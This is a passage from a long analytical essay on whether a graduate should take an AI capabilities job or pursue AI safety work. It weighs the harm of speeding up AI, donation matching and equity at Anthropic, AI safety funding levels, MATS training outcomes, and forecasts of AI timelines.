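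Christiano thought that bringing ChatGPT forward by a week had done little harm, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. If RLHF moved ChatGPT and every later model forward by the same week, the time between ChatGPT and dangerous AI stayed the same, and the lost week came from the years before ChatGPT. This reasoning works for research that needs modern models and for public concern prompted by ChatGPT, but not for anything that takes just as long when models arrive earlier, such as the training of a new generation of researchers.

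On the same reasoning, speeding up AI by a week does more harm now. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. This is consistent with his having thought in 2018 that a week's speedup did little harm. An engineer who starts capabilities work in 2027 should assume a higher *r* than one who started in 2018.

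The overlap goes further than RLHF. An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of later problems or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. Another expert thought that giving a model a better understanding of the world was a much more important source of misalignment risk than making it more useful. On that view, much of RLHF's direct effect is harmless, and most of the harm comes from the investment it attracts.

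Companies that want to slow only their capabilities research have to distinguish it from their other work. Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, but alignment and security work can proceed during that time. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which projects belong in each category.

### The benefits of arriving early

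Faster progress also brings the benefits of powerful AI sooner, if it goes well. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour as reasons not to take a slowdown lightly, although they want the United States to prepare for one. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that superintelligence might cure.

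In Bostrom's simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. When he allows for a delay in which AI becomes safer, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years.

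This calculation covers only people alive today. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse that viewpoint all things considered, and regarded it as one possible part of a more complicated view. The calculation also leaves *r* unchanged, because a cure that arrives a year sooner saves lives but doesn't make human extinction less likely. The graduate would have to count it as a separate benefit. A slowdown would not postpone every benefit, however. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped.

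Earlier AI would reduce existential risk if it protected humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AI too soon. In the model, humanity should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose that the chance of a safe launch is 80% and rises by 0.8 percentage points a year, which is 1% of its level. Waiting is then better if the other causes together carry a risk below 1% a year. If that risk is 0.1%, a year's delay loses 0.08 points and gains 0.8, so *r* is about 0.7.

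Aschenbrenner (2020), in Bostrom's summary, argues that faster growth could also improve humanity's long-run odds of survival, even while raising the risk in the short run. On this argument, humanity is in a period when it can build technologies capable of destroying it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety, and faster growth could shorten that period. For AI, this works only if the new wealth reaches safety work before dangerous systems arrive, and very fast AI progress may leave little time for that.

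### The price of a day

An effective altruist's rough online estimate valued a one-day delay of AGI at about $500 million. It used the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 per life, or about $0.50 per day of life. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the world has roughly 10 billion people, delaying it by one day gives them a billion expected days of life, worth about $0.50 each.

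One commenter objected that $0.50 is what it currently costs the best charities to provide a day of life, not what the day is worth, since people in rich countries would pay far more for one. Another problem is that the estimate assumes the catastrophe is just as likely as before and everyone who would die in it dies one day later. The $500 million would be the same if *r* were zero.

If delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, each day of delay could be worth about 110 times the original estimate. At Greenblatt's figure of 20 percentage points per year, a day's delay cuts the risk by about 0.055 percentage points. With 10 billion people, that saves 5.5 million lives on average, worth $55 billion at GiveWell's cost per life saved.

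The estimate also omits the benefits that a delay postpones. Suppose, as an extreme assumption, that AGI would immediately prevent all 170,000 daily deaths in the other 90% of cases. A day's delay would then mean about 153,000 more deaths on average, a loss valued at $1.5 billion. If *r* is zero, the delay causes a net loss of about $1 billion. The delay breaks even if each year of it lowers the risk of catastrophe by just under 0.4 percentage points, or by much less if the lives of future generations also count.

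## What the salary can do for AI safety

The machine learning job's financial benefit to AI safety is the extra amount the graduate would donate because of its higher pay. If she would donate $50,000 a year while working at the payments company and $60,000 at an AI company, the AI job adds $10,000 a year.

Taking an AI job can reduce how much someone is able to donate. An effective altruist asking for career advice online was choosing between working as a dentist for $200,000 a year and as a software engineer at a mid-level AI company for $150,000. (The aim was to prevent suffering on a vast scale, not extinction, but the arithmetic is the same.) If tax takes 30% and living costs are $60,000, the dentist can donate $80,000 a year and the engineer $45,000. The engineer's work itself would have to do enough good to make up for the $35,000 difference each year, as well as for any harm from speeding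 up AI.

A computer science graduate can't easily become a dentist, so the relevant comparison for her is still the payments company. But the example also shows that donations can rise faster than pay. The dentist earns a third more than the engineer and gives 78% more, because both spend the same amount on themselves.

### Pay and equity at a frontier company

Frontier companies pay much more. In late 2025 an online commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Much of such an offer is equity, meaning shares in the company or options to buy them at a fixed price. Shares normally vest over four years, so an employee who leaves after two keeps half of them.

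According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), Anthropic's board approved share grants worth $5.8 billion in the months after June 2026. Divided evenly among its 5,300 employees over four years, the grants come to about $270,000 per person per year, roughly half of the $550,000. The real grants are surely less even, and a 22-year-old would probably start on less.

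The fortunes of Anthropic's early staff are a poor guide to what she would earn. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so more than four fifths of the current staff joined later. Investors paid $14.10 a share in September 2025, and the company went public in November 2026 at $83. Shares worth $100,000 at the earlier price would have been worth $589,000 at the listing. For shares granted at $83 to grow by the same factor, Anthropic would have to be worth nearly $9 trillion.

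Her best job outside AI may also pay well. In the early 2020s, American software engineers started at around $110,000, and those at Google started at around $180,000 including shares and bonuses. Successful engineers could earn over $500,000 after a few years. Someone Anthropic wants to hire is more likely than most engineers to reach that level, so comparing her offer with an average engineer's pay would exaggerate how much more she would earn by working in AI.

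### Donation matching

Large technology companies often match their employees' donations up to about $10,000 a year, but Anthropic's scheme is far more generous. One of its employees wrote online that the company adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar that later staff donate, on up to a quarter of theirs.

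Other sources confirm these terms. A job advertisement from 2022 offered the 3:1 match on up to half of an equity grant. The Verge found that Anthropic's careers page offered the 1:1 match on up to a quarter of a grant. The company's filing for its stock market listing, which Protos quotes, applies the 1:1 ratio to offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later. Staff who joined on the old terms have kept them. On $275,000 of equity, the company would add at most $412,500 under the old terms and $68,750 under the new ones.

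A graduate who joined now would come under the 1:1 ratio. The table shows how much the AI job could add to her yearly donations in a few cases, with the dentist for comparison. It assumes that half of the $550,000 is equity, that she lives on $80,000, and that tax takes 30% of the first $250,000 and 40% of the rest. In the last row she gives 10% of her pay before tax, whichever job she has. The figures leave out tax relief on donations.

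| Choice | Gift from the other job | Gift from the AI job | Company match | Extra donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist on $200,000, or mid-level AI company on $150,000 | $80,000 | $45,000 | $0 | −$35,000 |
| Outside job on $250,000, or frontier company on $550,000 | $95,000 | $275,000 | $69,000 | $249,000 |
| Outside job on $500,000, or frontier company on $550,000 | $245,000 | $275,000 | $69,000 | $99,000 |
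| Outside job on $250,000, or frontier company on $550,000, giving 10% | $25,000 | $55,000 | $55,000 | $85,000 |

The second row is the best case for taking the job, but it assumes she lives on $80,000 while earning $550,000, which few people do. In the third row, more than two thirds of the extra donation comes from the match. She can count the match in full only if Anthropic would otherwise have done nothing useful with those shares, and other employers may not offer a match. According to The Verge, OpenAI was about 18 months late in letting staff donate their equity at all.

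Equity also takes time to turn into donations. Under the terms IBTimes UK describes, certain Anthropic staff could transfer 10% of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. A new employee has to wait for her shares to vest as well. In the meantime, the shares may affect her judgement of the company. Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders worry about staff who put money before the mission.

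### Who funds AI safety

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a site where donors fund projects directly, lists 13 main funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. An extra $249,000 from her would be about 1/7,400 of the 2026 total.

More than half of that total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution,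 a new alignment research organisation.

Growth like this would normally make each further dollar less useful, since funders tend to support the best projects first. If the benefit of funding rises with its logarithm, for example, a dollar does half as much good when total funding doubles, and a dollar in 2026 would do less than a third as much good as one in 2025. But this holds only if the supply of good projects stays the same, and that supply has probably grown. Coefficient's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers reported that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. However, the grantmaker was judging the team's own work, and the even larger increase in 2026 is too recent to assess.

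Coefficient now thinks people are scarcer than money. It writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), estimates that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in their first year. According to the post, if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

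Thirty million dollars is 120 times the largest extra donation in the table, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the engineer provides new money while a grantmaker decides where existing money goes and gets it there sooner. The grantmaker's contribution is therefore the value of spending $30 million a year earlier and perhaps more wisely, which could still be several million dollars. If it were 10% of the sum, it would be $3 million, or 12 times the engineer's $249,000.

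### Projects that still lack money

One reader of the recruitment post doubted that money was so plentiful, and named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR and MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. Coefficient may not have had time to look at its latest plans, or may think that the next project is useful but not quite good enough. The organisation may also want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is harder to find.

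That last reason favours small donors. A research group that gets 80% of its budget from one funder could lose most of its staff if that funder stopped giving. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main funder spends on AI safety. If so, where the graduate gives could matter more than which of two well-paid jobs she takes. Donating $95,000 from her salary at the payments company to a project three times as cost-effective as average does more good than giving $275,000 to an average one.

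Small projects also go unfunded. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new scheme run under Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding 58 more would have cost about $1.8 million, and the engineer's $249,000 would have paid for eight of them. Some of the 58 probably found money elsewhere. By November, BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made more than 1,200 grants, most of them small.

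Political work is another gap. The Moskovitz and Tuna foundation cannot legally fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while an individual can pay for both. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, will get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. But advocacy is less short of money than it was. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had doubled its support for Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, to $40 million. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support speed limits and off-switches for AI, and the fund recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round.

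Where the graduate works can limit where she can donate. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to distribute around $100 million in 2026, accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees, so she could give to it if she worked at the payments company but not if she were an engineer at Anthropic.

### The money from Anthropic's staff

A much larger sum may be coming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* estimates that the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats a TechCrunch estimate that other staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion. The match is 2.3 times the pledges, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged money comes from people on the old 3:1 matching terms.

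Only part of this will go to AI safety, because donors connected to effective altruism also support global health and animal welfare. If 10% of the staff pledges and the match went to AI safety over ten years, that would add $760 million a year, or about 41% of the 2026 total. At 30%, it would more than double the total. In the logarithmic model, a later donor's dollar would then do less than half as much good as a dollar does now, unless the number of good projects kept pace with the funding.

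Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens, concluded from this in December 2025 that if a lot of money will soon reach the charities you care about, a dollar given before it arrives is worth more than a dollar given afterwards. Coefficient agrees that money now is worth more than money in two years, mainly because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is a disadvantage for a graduate who starts work in 2027, because most Anthropic staff can sell or donate most of their shares from the spring of that year, before she has saved much. A donor who already has savings is in a much better position.

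The wave of Anthropic money could also be smaller or come later than people expect. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that nobody knows how much will come, because Anthropic's donors are just a collection of individuals. Effective altruists have been wrong about such money before. In 2022 people left well-paid jobs to start safety projects when FTX's charitable fund appeared, and it collapsed within months. Anthropic has real revenue, so a repeat of FTX's fraud is unlikely, but its share price could still fall a long way. A salaried donor outside AI offers some insurance, because her gifts don't depend on Anthropic's shares.

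### Whether donors keep their promises

A pledge is worth its face value only if the donor keeps it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom KSL quotes, thinks that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". His impression is of very rich people, so it is little evidence about engineers who give away part of their salary each year.

Anthropic's staff have begun to fulfil their pledges. They donated shares in August 2026, and the company matched their gifts with about 28 million shares, worth $2 billion. The match ratios ranged from 1:1 to 3:1, so staff must have given between $0.7 billion and $2 billion. The August match equals about 5% of the more than 550 million shares that Anthropic has reserved to match pledges made before the end of September. Most staff have had little opportunity to donate, so nobody can yet tell how much more they will give.

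The form of the pledge probably matters. One Anthropic employee described a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the most the company would match. The co-founders' 80% pledges are not binding. Many gifts will also go first into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors later recommend grants to charities. Donors can't take shares back from such a fund for personal use, but the shares do nothing for AI safety until the donor picks a recipient.

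The graduate should discount her own donation plans too. Giving an extra $249,000 a year for five years would total about $1.2 million. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 20% chance each year from the second year onward that she stops giving for good, the expected total falls to about $840,000. She can reduce that risk by donating as she earns, or by making a binding pledge before she gets used to the money.

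### Giving or working directly

Celeste, the blogger whom Nottingham answered, made the case for earning to give in December 2025. The argument rests on specialisation: someone who is good at writing software can do more by writing it and paying experts to do a charity's work than by doing that work badly. Donations can also rise much faster than income. In Celeste's example, a Londoner with living costs of 45,000 euros can give away 10,000 from take-home pay of 55,000, or 55,000 from take-home pay of 100,000. But a footnote treats AI safety as a partial exception, because it needs very good people and money can't simply solve that.

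Nottingham replied that the person in this example could donate for only two to six years before cheaper AI labour took over the job, and so would give less than $100,000 to $300,000 in total. With billions coming from Anthropic's employees, this seemed to Nottingham a poor use of years in which the person could help steer or prepare for advanced AI. Nottingham also noted that a few people earn vastly more than everyone else, and thought earning to give made sense mainly for those aiming to be among them. Celeste found the point about Anthropic employees' donations convincing but doubted that AI would transform the economy so soon, and added that donations from earning to give could fund other people's careers in AI safety.

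The graduate at a frontier company fits Nottingham's exception better than the Londoner does. Two to six years at $249,000 comes to $0.5 million to $1.5 million. But jobs that pay this much are often the ones that speed up AI most. Short timelines also weaken both sides of the argument, since someone who trains for years first may have little time left for safety work.

80,000 Hours lists earning to give separately from its AI-focused career paths, and has advised software engineers that they will probably do more good by working directly on a problem, even if they could earn high salaries. One of its reasons is that some organisations spend tens of millions of dollars a year, and a good engineer can make all of that spending more effective. An engineer who makes a safety group with a $20 million annual budget 10% more effective adds the equivalent of $2 million a year, eight times the largest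 extra donation in the table. An improvement of about 1.2% would match that donation.

Replaceability applies to that job too. If the next candidate would have made the group 9% more effective, hiring her instead adds only one percentage point, or $200,000. Safety groups receive many applications from beginners, so a graduate will often be in a similar position. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, finds a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". An applicant quoted in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026) asked whether everyone outside the top few percent was really expected to donate, volunteer or create their own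 role.

Higher salaries can attract some of the missing talent, and Coefficient encourages the groups it funds to raise them for this reason. In late 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund was advertising engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, some $200,000 to $300,000 below the reported Anthropic offer. The graduate's extra $249,000 could roughly close that gap for one experienced engineer, who might then leave a frontier company for safety work. Her donation would then take one person out of capabilities work as she went into it, and the safety group would gain someone with more experience than she has. The donation would achieve much less if the engineer was staying for the colleagues or the computing power, or if the safety group could already get the money from Coefficient.

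## What the skills are worth, and whether people switch to safety work

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, defended capabilities jobs for their training rather than their pay. In an online discussion, Kwa argued that most junior people who worry about AI and want technical work should start in capabilities. Kwa thought that safety had too few places for them and that a year or so of capabilities work would do little harm. Kwa estimated that ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on alignment. If so, a year of capabilities work does about a tenth as much harm as a year of alignment work does good, and someone who does one year of each loses 10% of their impact.

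Kwa preferred jobs applying AI over jobs building AGI, and warned against companies that have a bad safety culture and are explicitly trying to create AGI. The advice was meant for people who couldn't get a safety job in industry or a place on the MATS training programme.

The 10% depends on that last condition. One year of each is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 years of alignment work, compared with 1 for someone who idles for a year and then does alignment for a year. Someone who could have done alignment in both years loses 55%, nearly all of it from the missing year of alignment rather than from the harm.

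### Where the ratio comes from

Kwa's argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a field's effect grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount. One more person adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of people already in the field. If doubling the safety field does as much good as doubling the capabilities field does harm, and the capabilities field is ten times as large, one more person in capabilities does a tenth as much harm as one more person in safety does good. Without diminishing returns, a year of capabilities work would cancel a year of safety work.

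The assumption that the two doublings are equal in size can be supported by estimating how much one more person speeds up each field. With λ at 0.4, a year of work by one more person in a safety field of 500 puts safety research about seven hours ahead. A year of work by one more person in a capabilities field of 5,000 brings dangerous AI forward by 42 minutes, which leaves safety researchers 42 minutes less to work. So the harm is a tenth of the good, provided that λ is the same in both fields and that lost research time is the only harm. The harm is larger if governments also lose valuable time, and smaller if compute limits capabilities research more than safety research.

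The AI safety field has grown since Kwa wrote. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work by September 2025, up from 400 in total in 2022. Readers objected that the count leaves out many academics and Chinese institutes, and 80,000 Hours gives a figure of a few thousand people. With the illustrative 5,000 people in capabilities, the ratio of capabilities to safety staff is about 8 to 1 counting only technical safety staff, and 4.5 to 1 counting all 1,100. With 50,000 people in capabilities, it would be 45 to 1 or more.

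In 2023, MATS guessed that adding one of its typical fellows to safety work would offset the harm of adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation that hardly mattered. A commenter who appears to work at MATS puts the figure nearer 100, though they wouldn't call 10 crazy. MATS has an interest in a high number, since some of its fellows end up in capabilities work. Both guesses are about typical capabilities researchers, and the graduate would do more harm than one of them if she trained the largest models at a frontier company.

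### The chance of switching

Kwa's calculation assumes that the person does switch to safety work. If she switches only with probability *p*, a year of capabilities work followed by a possible year of safety work is worth *p* − 0.1 years of safety work, so her chance of switching must exceed 10% for the plan to do more good than harm.

A longer safety career lowers that threshold, and a longer stay in capabilities raises it. The table gives the break-even *p* for two ratios of field sizes. In the last row, if she doesn't switch after two years, she spends the next five on capabilities as well.

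| Plan | 10 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One year of capabilities, then perhaps one of safety | 10% | 22% |
| Two years of capabilities, then perhaps five of safety, otherwise leaves AI | 4% | 9% |
| Two years of capabilities, then perhaps five of safety, otherwise stays | 13% | 25% |

A serious plan to switch should clear most of these thresholds, but they come from comparing the job with doing nothing. She could also prepare for safety work in a harmless job. Suppose she has a 30% chance of moving into safety from the payments company, where she studies in the evenings, and a 40% chance from the AI company. At 10 to 1, the AI job is worth 5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.8 years of safety work if she leaves AI whenever she fails to switch, and the payments job is worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If she would stay in capabilities instead, the AI job is also worth 1.5, because the extra ten percentage points only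 offset the harm she does. Apart from the harm of staying in capabilities, an AI job that left her chance at 30% but made her a third more productive in safety would be worth the same as one that raised her chance to 40%.

### Whether the skills carry over

Kwa thought that people with a carefully chosen job would lose little more skill by moving from capabilities to safety than by moving from vision models to language models. A critic who had made that move as an undergraduate replied that very little carried over except general abilities such as programming, debugging and handling data. The critic thought that people who want to do alignment research should do it directly.

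Kwa also argued that capabilities work teaches faster because you can see whether something works. The critic compared this to looking for your keys under the streetlight because the light is better there, and thought that safety researchers have to learn to work without such clear feedback. Kwa had already granted that much experimental alignment research gives quick feedback too, so a beginner who needs quick feedback can choose an experimental safety project, if she can get one.

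MATS scores applicants to its experimental research track on research skill, machine learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested which of these scores predicted whether a mentor would shortlist a finalist, using data on 480 finalists. Relevant research skill was the strongest predictor, followed by mathematics and software engineering. The machine learning engineering score did not help predict shortlisting, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because an earlier round had already removed people with low total scores and the engineering scores overlap. MATS also counts research experience in an adjacent field at 85% of its value and in a distant field at 60%, and it found no reason in the data to change those discounts.

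So doing research in a capabilities job probably prepares the graduate much better than keeping training runs going. In practice, applicants also need some tangible research output, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd. An engineer whose employer keeps her work secret would have to produce that output in her own time.

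Mentors' choices are an imperfect guide to who will be good at safety research. MATS (2026) found that, in three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. All the information in an application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. One former fellow thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job than by going to MATS.

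### Other places to learn

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026, or 5.7%, with a range from 2.2% for compute infrastructure to 6.4% for experimental research. The computer science student who saw too few openings in safety believed the acceptance rate was 1%. MATS says fellows get 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing. People who apply again do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them pass the early rounds, though nobody knows whether they have improved or are just more determined. Applying takes far less time than a first job, so the graduate can apply before she accepts one and again while she works.

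Finding a job afterwards may be harder. In the 2025 count, 68 active technical safety organisations had 620 staff, about nine each. The largest was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with about 50. Technical staff had grown by 21% a year, or about 130 new posts a year at that size. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows, and there was more than one cohort in 2026. Hiring has probably sped up since the count, because funders such as Coefficient Giving have greatly increased their grants, but a place at MATS still doesn't guarantee a job.

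In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded in May, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that many safety organisations report shortages outside technical research, in operations and communications, and that government and policy also need people. Todd thinks that someone with no background in AI can get into such roles within a couple of months. A graduate who wants to manage people or run an organisation can learn to do so at least as well at the payments company as she could by training language models.

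A doctorate takes longer, often five years, but a student who works on a safety problem from the start is doing safety research in the meantime. In a career guide, one AI researcher advises beginners to find the best mentor they can, even outside alignment, and to make sure the mentor would welcome alignment-relevant work. Students can also leave early. Marius Hobbhahn began a machine learning doctorate to prepare for safety work, did safety research on the side, paused the doctorate, went to MATS in 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes his path alongside several other successes, but these examples are little evidence of how often this works.

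The graduate could also take a generalist role at a startup that builds products on other firms' models, which 80,000 Hours suggests as a way to learn how to get things done and how to use AI. Her work would still send some revenue to the developers of those models, but she wouldn't be improving the models herself. Another participant in Kwa's discussion suggested that more people take an ordinary job for three or four days a week and work on safety for the rest. This pays less, but she can start building a research record at once.

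### What former fellows do

Much of the data on careers after safety training comes from MATS. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had alignment jobs or internships and 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities, though two others gave the same answer too late to be counted. By their own descriptions, one of the three worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and another did both pretraining and alignment work there. The third was helping to build startups meant to make AI safer.

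People with a safety job may be more willing to answer such a survey. But MATS's wider record is similar, with 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 reported to be working in AI safety or security. The commenter who put the harm ratio near 100 said that MATS's long-run career data show eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities. Together these figures imply that about 10% work in capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

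The first months can be uncertain. In a smaller group, the fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on safety within five months, often independently, while 17% had no job by December. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and did so.

At Kwa's ratio, the alumni who go into capabilities work hardly reduce the benefit. Ten of them cancel out one person in safety, so if 80 of every 100 alumni go into safety and 10 into capabilities, the net gain is 80 − 1 = 79 people in safety. This arithmetic works only if none of the ten is exceptional. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if those efforts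 deserve the blame for the companies, they have probably done more harm than good. The grantmaker replied that they would then also deserve the credit for the whole movement against catastrophic risk, without which the world would face AI more blindly. Neither claim can be measured, but a single founder could clearly outweigh a great many ordinary alumni.

None of these figures gives *p* for the graduate. They describe people who had already chosen safety training and been selected for it, whereas she would take a capabilities job and plan to switch later. Coefficient Giving's surveys have a similar limit. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that one of the four main influences on their careers was a programme or organisation that its field-building team funded, and 25% named a university group. But the respondents already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so people who had planned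 to switch and never did would not have received the questionnaire.

### How long training takes to pay back

80,000 Hours thinks that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, but this depends on how many years of useful work remain. If the graduate has *T* years and could start safety work today, she does *T* years' worth of work without the training and 1.3 × (*T* − 1) with it. The two are equal when *T* is about 4.3. If she spends the training year on capabilities and does enough harm to cancel 0.1 years of safety work, the break-even point rises only to about 4.7, so the harm matters much less than the lost year.

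80,000 Hours expects the important opportunities to last another 4 to 15 years, because many would remain for some time after AGI arrives. If they last 4 years, training first yields slightly less than starting right away, with 3.9 years' worth of work instead of 4. If they last 15 years, it yields 18.2 years' worth instead of 15.

Crowding in the safety field makes the training look worse. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, a newcomer's marginal effect falls by about 17% a year, so early years count for more than later ones. The training then takes about seven years to become worthwhile. Kwa saw this risk but thought most people can build skills faster than the field gets crowded.

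Kwa also thought that safety work would be worth more close to the arrival of dangerous AI, which would favour preparing now. Kwa's critic expected the opposite, because by the time AI systems can do AI research, people will have to rely on whatever safety methods they already have. Another participant replied that someone still has to apply those methods, and that better AI systems first make safety research easier, by giving researchers something to test, and only later replace the researchers. If so, the value of a graduate's safety work would rise and then fall, and a graduate who mistimed her training could still be in it when her work would be worth most.

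Forecasters disagree about when AI will overtake human researchers. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected AI to match the best of them within a couple of years. In a debate later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. If the graduate starts in 2027 and her work stops mattering when AI overtakes it, she might have 3 years on Patel's view and 13 on Erdil's. A year of training would reduce 3 years' worth of work to 2.6 but increase 13 years' worth to 15.6.

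If she thinks the short and long scenarios are equally likely, she should still train, because training gives her an average of 9.1 years' worth of work instead of 8. But short timelines are likely to be more dangerous, and a year of safety work may do more good in them. Training is no longer worth it if a year of safety work does more than 6.5 times as much good in the short scenario as in the long one.

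All this assumes she could do safety work straight away. If nobody will hire or fund her yet, she gives up no safety work by training, and even a short safety career afterwards makes the training worthwhile. Todd doesn't think everyone has to plan for the shortest timeline, and points out that a new graduate and a senior government official are in very different positions. 80,000 Hours advises people under 24 to focus on building career capital, and those over 30 to use what they already have.

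### Skills that AI may soon replace

The value of the training also depends on whether employers will still need the skill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In spring 2026, one of its forecasters moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague shifted their date by a similar amount. A graduate who spends 2027 and half of 2028 learning to write training code could finish just as companies stop paying people to write it.

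One commenter on the field-building post thought that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replied that a beginner doesn't need five years of experience, particularly with AI models to help, and the grantmaker had seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year. The first commenter also said that mentors gain little from a newcomer who can't contribute to their research, so beginners may get fewer chances to learn even while safety organisations are short of senior staff. These are all opinions from people who train or hire newcomers, and nobody has yet followed a group that started after AI began to write most of the code.

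Todd advises looking for skills that gain value as AI improves, such as social skills, management and judgement in messy situations, and adds that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. American radiologists, whose jobs people have long expected AI to take, earn around $500,000 a year, because they spend only about a third of their time reading images. The same could happen to safety researchers for a while. As AI writes more of the code for their experiments, they would spend more of their time deciding which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. A capabilities job teaches those skills only to people who get to make such decisions, and junior staff often don't.

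### Surroundings, pay and equity

Value drift could lower *p* without her noticing. One participant in Kwa's discussion thought that people underestimate how much their surroundings change their beliefs, and described an acquaintance who disliked advertising, joined Google and gradually came to view advertising more favorably. No new argument had persuaded the acquaintance, who returned to the old view after leaving. This is a single secondhand anecdote, but that reversal is some evidence that the employer caused the change.

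Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of people who plan to leave for safety work lose the intention each year. After two years 72% still have it, and after five years 44%. Even 44% is well above the break-even probabilities in the table. Drift is more of a problem when she compares the AI job with one at the payments company, where her colleagues may have no opinion about AI risk but aren't paid to build the technology.

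The pay also makes it harder to leave. She would take a lower salary at a safety group and lose any unvested shares. If half of the reported Anthropic offer is equity, leaving after two years would cost her $550,000 in shares. Her donations add to the difficulty by giving her a respectable reason to stay another year. She can partly protect herself by keeping her spending within what a safety salary would cover.

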